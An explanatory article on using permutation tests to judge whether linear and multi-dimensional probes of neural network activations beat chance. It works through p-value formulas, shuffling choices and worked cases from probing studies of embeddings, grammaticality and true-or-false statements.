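# Permutation tests of whether multi-dimensional probes of neural networks beat chance

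## Probes, chance and the permutation test

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of an input from a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing that input. The property can be anything people can label, such as the tense of a sentence or whether a statement is true. The activations at one layer for one input form a vector of d dimensions, where d is several thousand in large language models. Training the probe does not change the network. When the probe predicts well, researchers tend to conclude that the activations carry information about the property.

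Luck is one possible reason that a probe scores well, and a permutation test checks for it. The researcher shuffles the labels to break their connection to the inputs, then retrains the probe and records its score. Repeating this many times shows the range of scores that chance alone produces, and the researcher can then check whether the real score is unusually high by comparison.

### Probes and their scores

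Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* describes two functions. The network f maps an input x to an output, and the probe g maps f_l(x), the network's activations at layer l, to the property z. In Belinkov's account, perhaps the earliest examples date from 2015, when Köhn and, in a separate paper, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word embeddings (one fixed vector for each word). Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for computer vision in 2016.

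The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each of the d activations by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant c: s = w · h + c, where w is the vector of weights and h is the vector of activations. The probe predicts one class if s is positive and the other if s is negative. Training finds the w and c that best fit the training labels.

A probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labels, so a good fit to the training examples is poor evidence. Researchers therefore report a held-out score, measured on examples the probe did not train on. When examples are scarce, they use cross-validation: they split the data into, say, five parts, train on four, score on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. The score may be accuracy (the share of correct answers) or AUROC (the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one,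 where 0.5 means no information). For probes that predict numbers, it is usually R², which is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to that of always predicting the mean. R² is negative when the probe does worse than predicting the mean.

"Multi-dimensional" can refer to a probe's input or to what the probe reads from it. Every probe of a large network has a multi-dimensional input, because d is large. A linear probe for a yes-or-no question reads only one direction in that space, the direction of w, so changing the activations at right angles to w doesn't change its output. A multi-dimensional probe in the stricter sense reads k directions or predicts k numbers at once, such as the latitude and longitude of a city. Its weights form a table with k rows and d columns, so with d = 4,096 and k = 10 there are 40,960 weights to fit, often to a few hundred examples. A permutation test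 uses a single number, so a researcher with several outputs has to decide how to combine their scores, perhaps by averaging R² over the k outputs. Each shuffle also has to move all k targets of an example together.

### Why 50% is not the score to beat

We need a baseline to judge whether a probe's score, such as the 87.8 in an example of Belinkov's, is high or low. For two classes, the usual baseline is 50%, the expected score of a coin toss. This nominal chance level can mislead for several reasons.

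When classes are unequal, a probe can have high accuracy without having learned anything about the statements. If 90 of 100 test statements are true, a probe that always answers "true" is 90% accurate. Some probing studies therefore compare a probe's accuracy with a majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. AUROC doesn't have this problem, because a probe that gives every statement the same answer gets 0.5 however unequal the classes are.

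Accuracy also varies by chance because samples are finite, just as 200 coin tosses rarely give exactly 100 heads. *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories*, a study of electrical recordings from the scalp, uses the binomial distribution to calculate how high accuracy must be to count as significant. With 200 trials and two classes, it must exceed 56% at the 0.05 level, 58% at 0.01 and 61% at 0.001. With 20 trials, the same formula gives a 0.05 threshold of 70%. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for psychiatric brain imaging, cites a matching result by Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in which various classifiers reached accuracies as high as 70% on small two-class data sets whose labels carried no information.

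The binomial threshold assumes a fixed probe and independent test examples. Cross-validation violates both assumptions, because the training sets overlap and each example is used for training in some rounds and for testing in others. Golland and Fischl (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Classification*, point out that the spread of scores across cross-validation trials therefore underestimates the uncertainty of their average. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) reports that cross-validated accuracies in brain-imaging studies typically have errors of around ±10%, and attributes these errors to small samples. An error of that size could make a probe with a true accuracy of 50% appear to have 60%.

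The researcher also has to choose the layer, the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and how to average activations over a text. If they try several options and report the best, the expected score under pure noise is no longer 50%, and no textbook formula gives the right figure for that combination of choices. A permutation test can estimate it, provided that the researcher repeats the whole analysis, including these choices, for each permutation.

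For R², even the nominal chance level of zero is doubtful. Zero is the score of a model that always predicts the mean, but a probe that has fitted noise in many dimensions usually does worse than that on new examples, so its R² is typically negative when there is no signal.

### The test in steps

1. Choose one score, such as held-out accuracy, before seeing any results.
2. Run the analysis with the true labels and record the score. This is the observed score.
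3. Shuffle the labels: reassign the existing labels to the examples at random. The activations stay where they are, and so do the class sizes.
4. Repeat the analysis with the shuffled labels, including the training of the probe, and record the new score.
5. Carry out steps 3 and 4 B times. The resulting B scores make up the permutation null.
6. Count the shuffled scores that are at or above the observed one, and call this number b. The p-value is p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

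In practice it can take some thought to decide which labels to shuffle and how much of the analysis to run again.

The null hypothesis is that the labels are independent of the activations. Computing a p-value also requires assuming that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Labels of independently collected examples are exchangeable. The assumption fails when, for instance, ten sentences come from one story and share a label, because shuffling labels individually separates ones that always occur together.

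The permutation test ranks the observed score together with the B shuffled scores, from highest to lowest. If the labels are exchangeable and the null hypothesis is true, the true labelling is just one more random labelling, so its score is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places. The probability that it is among the top k is therefore k/(B + 1). The p-value is the observed score's rank divided by B + 1, with the observed score placed below any shuffled scores it ties with. When the null hypothesis is true, a researcher who rejects it whenever p ≤ 0.05 will therefore be wrong at most 5% of the time. This holds for any kind of probe, any d and any distribution of scores.

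### The added ones

Many programs leave out the ones and compute b/B, the share of shuffled scores that reach the observed score. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this makes the test invalid, even though b/B is an unbiased estimate of the tail probability. When the null hypothesis is true, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to B, so b/B is zero with probability 1/(B + 1). A researcher who rejects the null whenever b/B ≤ α therefore does so wrongly with probability (⌊Bα⌋ + 1)/(B + 1), where the brackets mean rounding down. For 20 shuffles and α = 0.05, this is 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly double the intended rate. For 1,000 shuffles it is 5.1%, which hardly matters in a single test.

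P-values of exactly zero are a serious problem when a researcher runs many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have a p-value of exactly zero, which stays significant under any correction for multiple testing. A researcher who fits a separate probe at every layer and word position has the same problem on a smaller scale.

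The 1 in the numerator counts the true labelling, which is one of the possible orders and always reaches its own score. The 1 in the denominator adds it to the total. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the proofs and also explains that if the unshuffled order is included among the draws, the formula is the fraction of draws that reach the true labelling's score.

The smallest possible p is therefore 1/(B + 1), which is 0.01 with 99 shuffles and 0.001 with 999. Reporting p < 0.001 from 100 shuffles is an arithmetical mistake, however good the probe. Random shuffles may also repeat one another or match the true labelling, which makes the p from the formula slightly too large. In Phipson and Smyth's example, with two groups of five and 100 shuffles, none of which reaches the observed score, the formula gives 0.0099 and the exact value is 0.0080.

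### Eight prompts

With very few examples, a permutation test can go through every labelling. Take eight prompts, four about animals and four about tools. There are 70 ways to choose which four carry the label "animal", and under the null hypothesis all 70 are equally likely. Suppose the probe uses one direction, fixed in advance, so that each prompt becomes a single number. Training then means choosing a cut-off and which side of it counts as "animal". Eight prompts are too few to hold any out, so the score is accuracy on the same eight prompts.

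Suppose the four animal prompts have the four highest numbers, so the probe separates the classes perfectly. Two of the 70 labellings allow this: the true one and its mirror image, in which every animal prompt is labelled "tool" and every tool prompt "animal". The probe scores 100% on the mirror image by learning the opposite rule. Every other labelling mixes high and low numbers in at least one class, so p = 2/70, or about 0.029.

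Random shuffles would give nearly the same result. Of 999 shuffles, about 29 should hit one of the two perfect labellings, which gives p ≈ 0.03. More shuffles cannot lower this, because there are too few prompts. Phipson and Smyth describe the general case, in which the two groups are the same size and the score ignores their names, so only half of the labellings give distinct scores. Here that half is 35, and 1/35 equals 2/70.

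The example also shows that extra directions make a perfect score easier to reach by chance. If the probe reads two directions, and the eight prompts lie around a ring in that plane with the animals next to each other, a straight line can separate any four neighbours from the rest. Eight of the 70 labellings then allow a perfect score, and p rises to 8/70, or 0.11. With seven directions, a linear probe can in general fit all 70 labellings, so a perfect score on the training prompts has p = 1.

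### From teacups to classifiers

Ronald Fisher used the same count of 70 in *The Design of Experiments* (1935). A lady claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. In Fisher's design, she gets eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and has to pick out the four with milk first. A lady without the ability gets all four right with probability 1/70, and at least three right with probability 17/70 (Hemerik and Goeman, 2020, *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*). Her perfect answer has half the p-value of the perfect probe because a probe refitted after every label was swapped would also score 100%, whereas her answer would score zero against the swapped labels.

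Hemerik and Goeman use the tea experiment to distinguish randomization tests from permutation tests, which statisticians often confuse. The tea experiment calls for a randomization test, because the experimenter randomised the order of the cups and so made the 70 orders equally likely by design. A permutation test, in their sense, relies on random sampling instead. For example, a thought experiment of Fisher's from 1936 compares the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen. Nobody assigned the men their nationality at random, so the test is valid only if the men are independent draws from their populations. Most probing studies are of this second type. A sentence is in the past tense because someone wrote it that way, so exchangeability is an assumption about how the researcher collected the sentences. It would hold by design only if the researcher had set the label at random, for instance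 by inserting a certain word into a randomly chosen half of the prompts.

They also pass on a warning against using only "balanced" permutations, as some researchers have done. These move exactly half of each class into the other. For the eight prompts this would leave 36 labellings, with the true one and its mirror image both missing. The argument that the true labelling is equally likely to take any place in the line then no longer holds, and the test tends to produce far too many false positives.

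E. J. G. Pitman generalized such tests in 1937 and 1938. Fisher had assumed that one would go through all permutations, which is impractical beyond small samples (two classes of 50 allow about 10²⁹ labellings). Meyer Dwass examined using a random subset of the permutations in 1957, and cheap computers later made this routine.

Permutation tests of trained classifiers came from fields with many measurements and few cases. Golland and Fischl compared the thickness of the cortex, measured at densely spaced points over the whole surface of the brain, in 50 patients with Alzheimer-type dementia and 50 healthy people. Their classifier was linear, like most probes. For each setting they averaged its error over 1,000 random splits into training and test sets, then repeated all 1,000 on each of 10,000 relabelled data sets, which took about ten million training runs. With 40 training cases, accuracy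 was 70% or 71% for test sets of 10, 20 and 40 people, but the p-values were 0.17, 0.05 and 0.007 respectively. Nearly the same accuracy can therefore be insignificant or highly significant, depending on the size of the test set. (They do not add one to the numerator and denominator of the p-value, which makes no visible difference at 10,000 permutations.) They call significance a weaker guarantee than a bound on the classifier's true error, and the test does not show whether accuracy would stay near 71% in other patients.

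In 2010, Ojala and Garriga described label shuffling in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* as a test in extensive use in computational biology. The Python library scikit-learn now includes an implementation and cites their paper. According to its documentation, a high p-value may mean that the data have no structure, or that the classifier was unable to use the structure that is there.

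Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov (2016), in *The Classification Permutation Test*, brought the idea to the social sciences and explained why it suits models with many weights. Their test stays valid even if the score is accuracy on the training data, as in the example of the eight prompts, because a classifier that overfits the true labels also overfits the shuffled ones. They compared it with a standard alternative, the likelihood ratio test for logistic regression, on records of 1,003 defendants in drug cases. They assigned the defendants to judges at random, so that any differences between the groups were due to chance, and counted how often the standard test detected a difference. It did so in 5% to 7% of runs with 22 coefficients and in 34% to 37% of runs with 206, which is still far fewer than the number of weights in a typical probe.

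## The basic test, on probes for states of mind in text embeddings

Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, ran a permutation test that follows the steps above almost exactly. Zhao wanted to know whether a probe can use a sentence's text embedding, a vector that a language model computes for a whole text, to predict the state of mind the sentence expresses.

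### Sentences, embeddings and probes

Zhao built a data set of 636 short English sentences, most of them in the first person, and labeled each with a tier and a score. The seven tiers run from Collapse (despair, self-blame) through Striving, Conflict, Activation, Growth and Clarity to Unity (compassion, peace). The score runs from −5 to 5 on the same spectrum. For example, a sentence whose speaker makes everything worse and sees no way out scores −4.5. Zhao describes the labels as coarse annotations without clinical meaning.

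Four of the five representations come from the embedding models BGE, MPNet, MiniLM and Qwen3-Embedding. The fifth comes from the activations of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, at layer 24 and the last token of the sentence. The vectors have 384 dimensions for MiniLM, 768 for MPNet, 1,024 for BGE and Qwen3-Embedding, and 2,048 for Qwen2.5.

Zhao predicted the scores with ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. Training finds the w and c that minimise Σ(y − w · h − c)² + λ|w|², where y is the true score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because each probe trains on only about 509 sentences, and four of the five representations have more dimensions than that. Without a penalty, a linear probe on any of those four could in general fit any training scores exactly, including shuffled ones.

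For the tiers, Zhao used multinomial logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates for each of the seven tiers and predicts the tier with the highest sum. Only the differences between the sums affect the prediction, so this probe uses six directions, whereas the ridge probe uses one. The probe's score is the weighted F1, which is the average of the tiers' F1 scores, weighted by the number of sentences in each tier. A tier's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of sentences assigned to the tier that belong there, and recall, the share of the tier's sentences that the probe assigns to it.

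Zhao randomly split the sentences into 80% for training and 20% for testing, repeated this 20 times, and averaged the held-out scores. This gives each representation one average R² and one average F1, which are the observed scores for the permutation test.

### Two hundred shuffles

For each shuffle, Zhao reordered all 636 labels, trained new probes on the same 20 splits and averaged their scores in the same way. With 200 shuffles, 20 splits, five representations and two kinds of label, this meant training 40,000 probes. That is feasible because linear probes on a few hundred sentences train quickly.

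| Representation | Dimensions | Ridge R² | p | Tier F1 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 1,024 | 0.791 | 0.00498 | 0.715 | 0.00498 |
| MPNet | 768 | 0.740 | 0.00498 | 0.700 | 0.00498 |
| MiniLM | 384 | 0.632 | 0.00498 | 0.653 | 0.00498 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 1,024 | 0.762 | 0.00498 | 0.699 | 0.00498 |
| Qwen2.5, layer 24 | 2,048 | 0.778 | 0.00498 | 0.568 | 0.00498 |

None of the shuffled averages reached the observed one in any of the ten tests. Zhao's histograms show the shuffled scores clustering near chance, far below the real scores. A table of the shuffled scores' means and 95th percentiles would also have helped readers see how much of each real score chance can explain.

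The p-values are all equal because 1/201 is the lowest value that 200 shuffles allow, as Zhao points out. A probe that only just beat the best shuffle would have the same p-value as one that predicted every score perfectly, so the p-values cannot be used to rank the representations. For example, Qwen2.5 has the second-highest R² and the lowest F1, but the same p-value for both.

The true p-value is the one we would get by trying every possible shuffle. If it were 0.015, all 200 shuffles would fall short of the real score only about 5% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with any true p-value from practically zero to about 0.015.

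The floor on p also matters when a researcher corrects for multiple tests. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p by the number of tests, so with ten tests the lowest possible corrected p is 10 × 0.00498 = 0.0498, just under 0.05. With eleven tests, no result could have been significant after correction, however high the scores. To get corrected p-values of 0.001 in ten tests, Zhao would have needed at least 9,999 shuffles.

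More shuffles still wouldn't give a sensible ranking of the representations, because each test's null hypothesis concerns only one representation. To compare BGE with Qwen2.5, whose R² values differ by 0.013, a researcher would test the hypothesis that both predict equally well. One way is to choose at random, for each sentence, whether to swap the two models' errors, and then recompute the difference in R².

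### Keeping the probe or refitting it

Zhao trained new probes for every shuffle. It would have been cheaper to train a probe once and shuffle only the labels of the test sentences. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing*, describe both procedures for a single split into training and test data:

- In a half-permutation test, the researcher trains the classifier once, on the true labels. Each shuffle reorders the test labels, and the same classifier gets a new accuracy.
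- In a full permutation test, each shuffle reorders all the labels, and the researcher trains and tests a new classifier.

Both are valid for any sample size and any number of dimensions, but they serve different purposes. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, an earlier version of the paper, explain that the half-permutation test shows whether this particular classifier differs from chance. The full test shows whether it is possible to learn any classifier that does. (In practice, "any" means any that the chosen training method can find.)

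Suppose a company wants to know whether its finished lie-detection probe works on a new set of statements. It should keep the probe fixed and shuffle the labels of the new statements. It shouldn't refit the probe, because it won't use the refitted versions. Zhao, however, wanted to know whether embeddings contain information about states of mind. Refitting is the right choice for that question, because no single probe matters and each score in the table comes from 20 different ones.

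With a fixed probe, the null distribution is close to that of a series of coin tosses. If there are 128 test sentences, half of them in each class, and the probe assigns half to each class, the shuffled accuracies have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 4.4 points. These accuracies can take only a limited number of values, so ties are common. Kim and colleagues say that full permutation may detect real effects more often for this reason. Ramdas and colleagues also prefer it, though they had no formal analysis supporting this and expected the difference to be small.

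Keeping the probe fixed is faster, and it also means that only the test labels need to be exchangeable. Suppose a researcher trains the probe on textbook sentences and tests it on forum posts, and one source has many more positive examples than the other. Shuffling labels across both sets would break the exchangeability assumption, but shuffling them only among the forum posts would not necessarily do so.

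### Shuffling only the training labels

Some researchers instead shuffle the training labels, refit the probe and score it on the true test labels. This is valid for one fixed split. If the training labels are exchangeable given everything else, the argument from ranks applies to them. The p-value then indicates whether the probe learned anything from the true training labels that helps on the test set.

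The argument fails when the score is averaged over several splits, because the same sentence is in the training set of one split and the test set of another. It then has a shuffled label in the first and its true label in the second. No single relabelling of the data produces this combination, so the observed average, which uses one labelling throughout, is not comparable with the shuffled ones.

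Drawing a fresh shuffle of the training labels for every split can make the null distribution much too narrow. Scores from different splits correlate because they use the same sentences and labels, so averaging 20 of them reduces random variation less than averaging 20 independent scores would. Suppose the correlation between any two splits is 0.2 when there is no signal. The standard deviation of the average is then √(0.2 + 0.8/20), or 0.49, times that of a single split. With a fresh shuffle for every split, the shuffled scores are nearly independent, and the factor is √(1/20), or 0.22. The null distribution is then less than half as wide as it should be, and a test at the 0.05 level gives a false positive about 23% of the time.

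Zhao avoided this by shuffling the labels once, before splitting, and using the shuffled labels for training and testing in all 20 splits. This also works for cross-validation.

### What to repeat in each shuffle

*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026), a paper on health data from wearable sensors and phones, gives the rule that every step using the labels must be rerun each time they are shuffled. The researcher must also fix the analysis in advance and apply it in the same way to the true and shuffled labels.

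For a typical probe, the rule works out as follows.

**Scaling** usually means subtracting the mean of each dimension and dividing by its standard deviation. This doesn't use the labels, so shuffling them doesn't change the result if the splits stay the same. The researcher can then compute it once per split and store it.

**PCA** (principal component analysis) replaces the d dimensions with the few directions along which the activations vary most. It doesn't use the labels either, so the researcher can store it in the same way. But if the researcher picks the number of directions that gives the best accuracy, that choice depends on the labels, and the researcher must repeat it for every shuffle. Keeping only the dimensions that correlate with the label also depends on the labels, so the researcher must repeat that selection too.

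**Tuning**, such as trying several values of λ, always uses the labels, so it must be repeated for each shuffle. Refitting the probe with the λ that worked best on the true labels isn't enough.

**Splitting** uses the labels if the researcher balances the classes across folds. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) describes rebuilding the folds after each shuffle as standard practice in brain imaging, because shuffling the labels upsets the balance. Alve also rebuilds them. Splits made without the labels don't need rebuilding.

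If the observed score is a mean over 20 splits, each shuffled score must also be a mean over 20 splits. *Deep Learning in current Neuroimaging* (2021) builds its null distribution for tenfold cross-validation from single folds, so 100 shuffles give 1,000 values. Single folds vary more than averages do, so comparing an average with single folds would make the test too strict. The ten folds of a shuffle also share the same labelling, so the 1,000 values provide less information than 1,000 separate shuffles would.

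Alve simulated what happens when researchers leave the choice of method out of the permutation test. Each simulated study had 40 participants and no real effect, and the analysis picked the best of eight candidate methods, each a combination of features and a classifier. The test gave a false positive in 24% of studies when Alve refitted only the winner on the shuffled labels, compared with 4% when each shuffle included the search for the best method. With a single candidate, the two procedures gave the same result, as they should. Each condition had only 25 to 30 simulated studies, and the 24% is 6 out of 25, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 45%. Leaving out the search certainly raises the false positive rate, though, because the best of eight scores is on average higher than the score of a method fixed in advance.

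The rule does not correct for choices that researchers made earlier, while looking at results. Zhao chose layer 24 of Qwen2.5 partly for how well a probe could predict the scores from it in a preliminary comparison of layers, and the 200 shuffles do not include this comparison. With an R² of 0.778, the choice of layer is very unlikely to have made noise look like signal, but it could have if the score had been near chance.

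### How many shuffles

The p-value from random shuffles is an estimate that varies slightly from one set of shuffles to another. Its standard error is approximately √(p(1 − p)/B), where B is the number of shuffles. For p = 0.05, this is 0.015 with 200 shuffles, 0.007 with 1,000 and 0.002 with 10,000. A reported 0.05 from 200 shuffles is therefore consistent with true values between about 0.02 and 0.08. Alve reports a binomial confidence interval with each p-value for this reason.

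The number of shuffles matters most when the p-value is near the threshold. If the true p-value is 0.03, a researcher who uses 200 shuffles has about an 8% chance of getting a value above 0.05 and calling the result insignificant. With 1,000 shuffles this almost never happens. The number matters much less for Zhao's probes, because even the nearest shuffled score is far from the real one.

With the added ones in the formula, the test is valid for any B, but a small B makes the p-value less reproducible. Kim and colleagues prove that, at the 0.05 level, 20 shuffles are enough for the probability of detecting a real effect to approach one as the data grow, provided that the classifier's true accuracy stays above chance by some fixed amount. This result is about very large samples and is not a recommendation. Ramdas and colleagues say the usual number is in the hundreds to thousands. For linear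 probes, 1,000 is a reasonable default, and a researcher can run more if p is close to the threshold or there are many tests to correct for.

### A t-test between real and shuffled runs

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used shuffled labels in a different way. They tested whether a linear probe can distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 language models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. The probe's direction is the difference between the mean activations of the two classes, so there is nothing to tune.

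They fitted each probe 100 times, each time to a different random subset, usually of 1,600 sentences. They fitted null probes in the same way, but shuffled the labels of the fitting sentences. A probe counted as successful if the mean accuracy of its real runs was at least five percentage points higher than that of its null runs, and the difference was significant under Welch's t-test after a correction for multiple tests.

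Welch's t is the difference between the two means divided by √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the runs and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, which the researcher chooses. Suppose the real runs are one point better on average, the standard deviation is three points in both groups, and the number of sentences stays fixed. With 10 runs of each kind, p is 0.47. With 100 it is 0.02, and with 1,000 it is about 10⁻¹³.

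The test treats the runs as independent measurements, which they are not. Li and Kim draw 1,600 of 2,000 sentences for each run, so two runs share 1,280 sentences on average. More runs give a more precise estimate of how the probe does on these sentences, but no more information about other sentences.

This can make a chance difference statistically significant. If 2,000 independent test sentences have labels unrelated to the activations, the accuracy of a probe with a fixed direction will typically be about 1.1 points off 50%. The real probes share much of their training data, so they have similar directions and tend to have similar errors, which remain when their accuracies are averaged. The null probes have a new random direction in each run, so their errors mostly cancel out. With enough runs, almost any such difference will be significant in the t-test.

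Li and Kim's criterion therefore depends mostly on its five-point margin. They based the margin on a sensible control. When two sentences differ in grammaticality, the ungrammatical one often goes wrong at a particular word, and the activations just before that word cannot yet reflect the error. Probes fitted to those activations on single data sets differed from their null probes by between −2.62 and +1.65 points, so five points is a cautious threshold. It is also more than four times the 1.1 points expected by chance for 2,000 sentences. The margin offers less protection for smaller data sets. One of their benchmarks has sets with as few as 280 sentences, where the chance error is typically three points and about one probe in twenty would exceed the margin by luck.

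In their first experiment, Li and Kim fitted the probes to example sentences from the linguistics literature and tested them on 67 other data sets. The number of data sets that met the criterion ranged from 9 for the smallest model to 63 for a model with 14 billion parameters. The margin makes it unlikely that many of these successes are accidents, but we can't tell from the p-values how unlikely.

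A permutation test would need only a small change. For each shuffle, Li and Kim would relabel the whole fitting set once, carry out all 100 runs with those labels and record the mean, then rank the real mean among the shuffled means. Extra runs would make each mean more precise without pushing p towards zero. Shuffling only the fitting labels would be valid because the fitting and test sentences come from different data sets. The test would also take little computation, since fitting one of these probes takes little more than calculating two averages.

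### A small p-value is not a large effect

As in Golland and Fischl's study, a p-value depends on the amount of data as well as on how good the probe is. If a fixed probe for two equally common classes gets 52% of 10,000 test sentences right, p is about 0.00003. If it gets 65% of 20 sentences right, p is 0.13. The probe with 52% is almost useless as a classifier, even though we can be confident that it beats chance. Alve gives a real example of the opposite case, a classifier for depressive symptoms that had an AUROC of 0.636 but a p-value of 0.17, using smartphone data from 38 students. The 95% interval runs from 0.388 to 0.858, so the true AUROC might be 0.5 or well above 0.636.

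A non-significant result can also come from an insensitive score. Accuracy counts whether each prediction is right but ignores by how much. Kim and colleagues calculate that, for one common linear classifier and normally distributed data in many dimensions, a direct test for a difference in means needs about 56% as many examples as a test based on accuracy to achieve the same power.

The probes in Zhao's study perform far better than they need to for significance. A fixed probe tested on 636 new sentences would reach p = 0.05 with a correlation of about 0.065 between its predictions and the true scores, which would explain less than half a percent of the variance in those scores. The BGE probe explains 79%. Its mean squared error of 1.76 corresponds to a typical error of 1.3 points on the scale from −5 to 5, compared with 2.9 points for always predicting the mean. A reader learns far more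 about the probe from these figures than from p = 0.00498.

Zhao also trained the same probes on TF-IDF vectors, which represent a sentence by the words and word pairs it contains and give more weight to rare ones. These probes achieved an R² of 0.444 and an F1 of 0.421. Zhao reports no permutation test for them, but scores this high on 636 sentences would almost certainly have given the same p-value of 1/201, the lowest the test allows. The test therefore could not have distinguished a language model's embeddings from word counts. The difference in R² between 0.444 for TF-IDF and 0.791 for the embeddings is better evidence that the embeddings represent more than vocabulary, although Zhao mentions that sentences in the higher tiers may have a more contemplative style, which a probe could use.

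In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between the two kinds of comparison. They trained probes on five language models to predict, for example, whether a person in a story acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent harm. At each layer, they compared the probes' accuracy with that of a shuffled-label control. The probes beat the control, which stayed near 50%, in all five models. But they report that the probes also beat TF-IDF across most layers only in the three models with at least four billion parameters.

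## True-or-false probes that scored below 50%

A 2024 discussion on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, described probes whose held-out accuracies were well below the 50% expected by chance. The accuracies were this low because a balanced data set had been split at random, which also affects what shuffles make a fair comparison.

### Alice, Bob and the word "not"

The discussion began with Sam Marks's 2024 post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. The XOR of two properties is true when exactly one of them is true. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested that if linear probes can read two properties from a language model's activations, a linear probe can often read their XOR too, even if the model has no obvious use for it. Marks wrote the post to try to disprove this.

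The statements came from two data sets in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). One contains sentences such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and the other contains the same sentences with "not" inserted. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, then trained logistic probes for three properties (starts with "Alice", contains "not", is true) and for their XORs. The activations came from the full stop of each statement, in layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model with 5,120 dimensions per layer. Each data set had about 1,500 statements. Marks trained on 80% of each, about 2,400 in total, and tested on the remaining 600 or so.

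The XOR probes were almost perfectly accurate, and Marks conceded the point. A commenter tried something similar on Amazon reviews with another model. Probes for the two separate properties were over 90% accurate, but the XOR probe reached 75% at best.

A linear probe can get 75% even if the activations don't represent the XOR, because "at least one is true" agrees with "exactly one is true" in three of the four possible cases. Probes trained on shuffled labels would still score around 50%, so 75% would be highly significant in a permutation test. That result would correctly indicate that the activations predict the label, but it would not be evidence that the model represents an XOR.

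The low scores appeared in a control experiment in which Marks shuffled the network's weights. Probes of the shuffled network could still detect "Alice" and "not", but they scored no higher than 75% on the XOR of the two and could not detect truth. A commenter asked how accuracy could be below 50%, since a probe that finds only noise should learn to always give the more common answer. Bad luck is not a good explanation, because the standard deviation of chance accuracy is two percentage points for 600 independent test statements. *Cross-validation failure* describes errors of ±10%, but those come from much smaller samples.

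### How many labellings a probe can fit

One suspect is the probe's capacity, meaning its ability to fit arbitrary labels. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many labellings a linear classifier can fit. Take n points in d dimensions, in general position (without special alignments, such as three points on one line). The share of all labellings for which some hyperplane separates the two classes is

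2^−(n−1) × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)],

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n−1. This is also the probability of getting at most d heads in n−1 tosses of a fair coin. If n is at most d+1, there cannot be more than d heads, so a hyperplane can separate every labelling. At n = 2(d+1), the share is exactly one half. For LLaMA-2-13B, these two points are at 5,121 and 10,242 examples, and the share falls steeply around the second.

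| Training examples (d = 5,120) | Share of labellings a linear probe can fit |
|---|---|
| 2,400 | 100% |
| 8,000 | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 99.2% |
| 10,242 | 50% |
| 10,500 | 0.6% |

Because a linear probe has 5,120 weights and only 2,400 training statements, it can fit any labels, provided the activations are in general position and no penalty on the weights prevents a perfect fit. The same is true of a probe with several yes-or-no outputs, because each output has its own 5,120 weights.

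Training accuracy is useless as a score here because the probe fits every shuffle perfectly, as it did with the eight prompts and seven directions. The p-value is therefore always 1, so the test is valid but never detects anything. Using training accuracy would require more examples, fewer dimensions or a heavy penalty on the weights. With 10,500 examples, for instance, the probe would rarely fit random labels perfectly, so a perfect fit would be good evidence of a signal.

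Capacity explains why the probe could fit noise, but a probe that fits noise should score around 50% on held-out data, not well below. Marks's next experiment also suggests that capacity is not the whole explanation. It used 10,000 new inputs, each made up of random text written by LLaMA-13B, a next word that the model ranked either most likely or 100th most likely, then "true" or "false", then "banana" or "shed". Marks described the experiment mainly as a check that the very low accuracies do not occur with more data, and was satisfied that they did not. If the split was again 80/20, the probes trained on 8,000 inputs, few enough for them to fit practically any labelling, so the very low accuracies disappeared even though the probes had ample capacity.

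### Ten statements about India

Marks and the commenters agreed that the scores fell below 50% because the training and test labels were not independent. Suppose a data set contains ten statements that mention India, five true and five false, and a random split puts eight of them in the training set. With no better signal to use, the probe learns which label is more common for "India" in the training set and predicts it for the other two statements.

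The two held-out statements have the same label with probability 4/9. If both are true, the training set has three true statements and five false ones, so the probe predicts "false" and gets both wrong. If both are false, it predicts "true" and gets both wrong. With probability 5/9, one is true and the other false. The training set then has four of each, and the probe gets one right whichever label it predicts. Its expected accuracy is 5/9 × 1/2 = 5/18, or about 28%, and its accuracy never exceeds 50%.

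The effect is weaker for larger topics, because removing a few statements hardly changes the balance of the rest. With the same 80/20 split, the expected accuracy is about 42% for a balanced topic of 100 statements and 47.5% for one of 1,000. Even the strategy the commenter expected, always giving the more common answer in the training set, would average 48.5% on the 3,000 city statements, because the label that is more common in training is necessarily less common in the test set.

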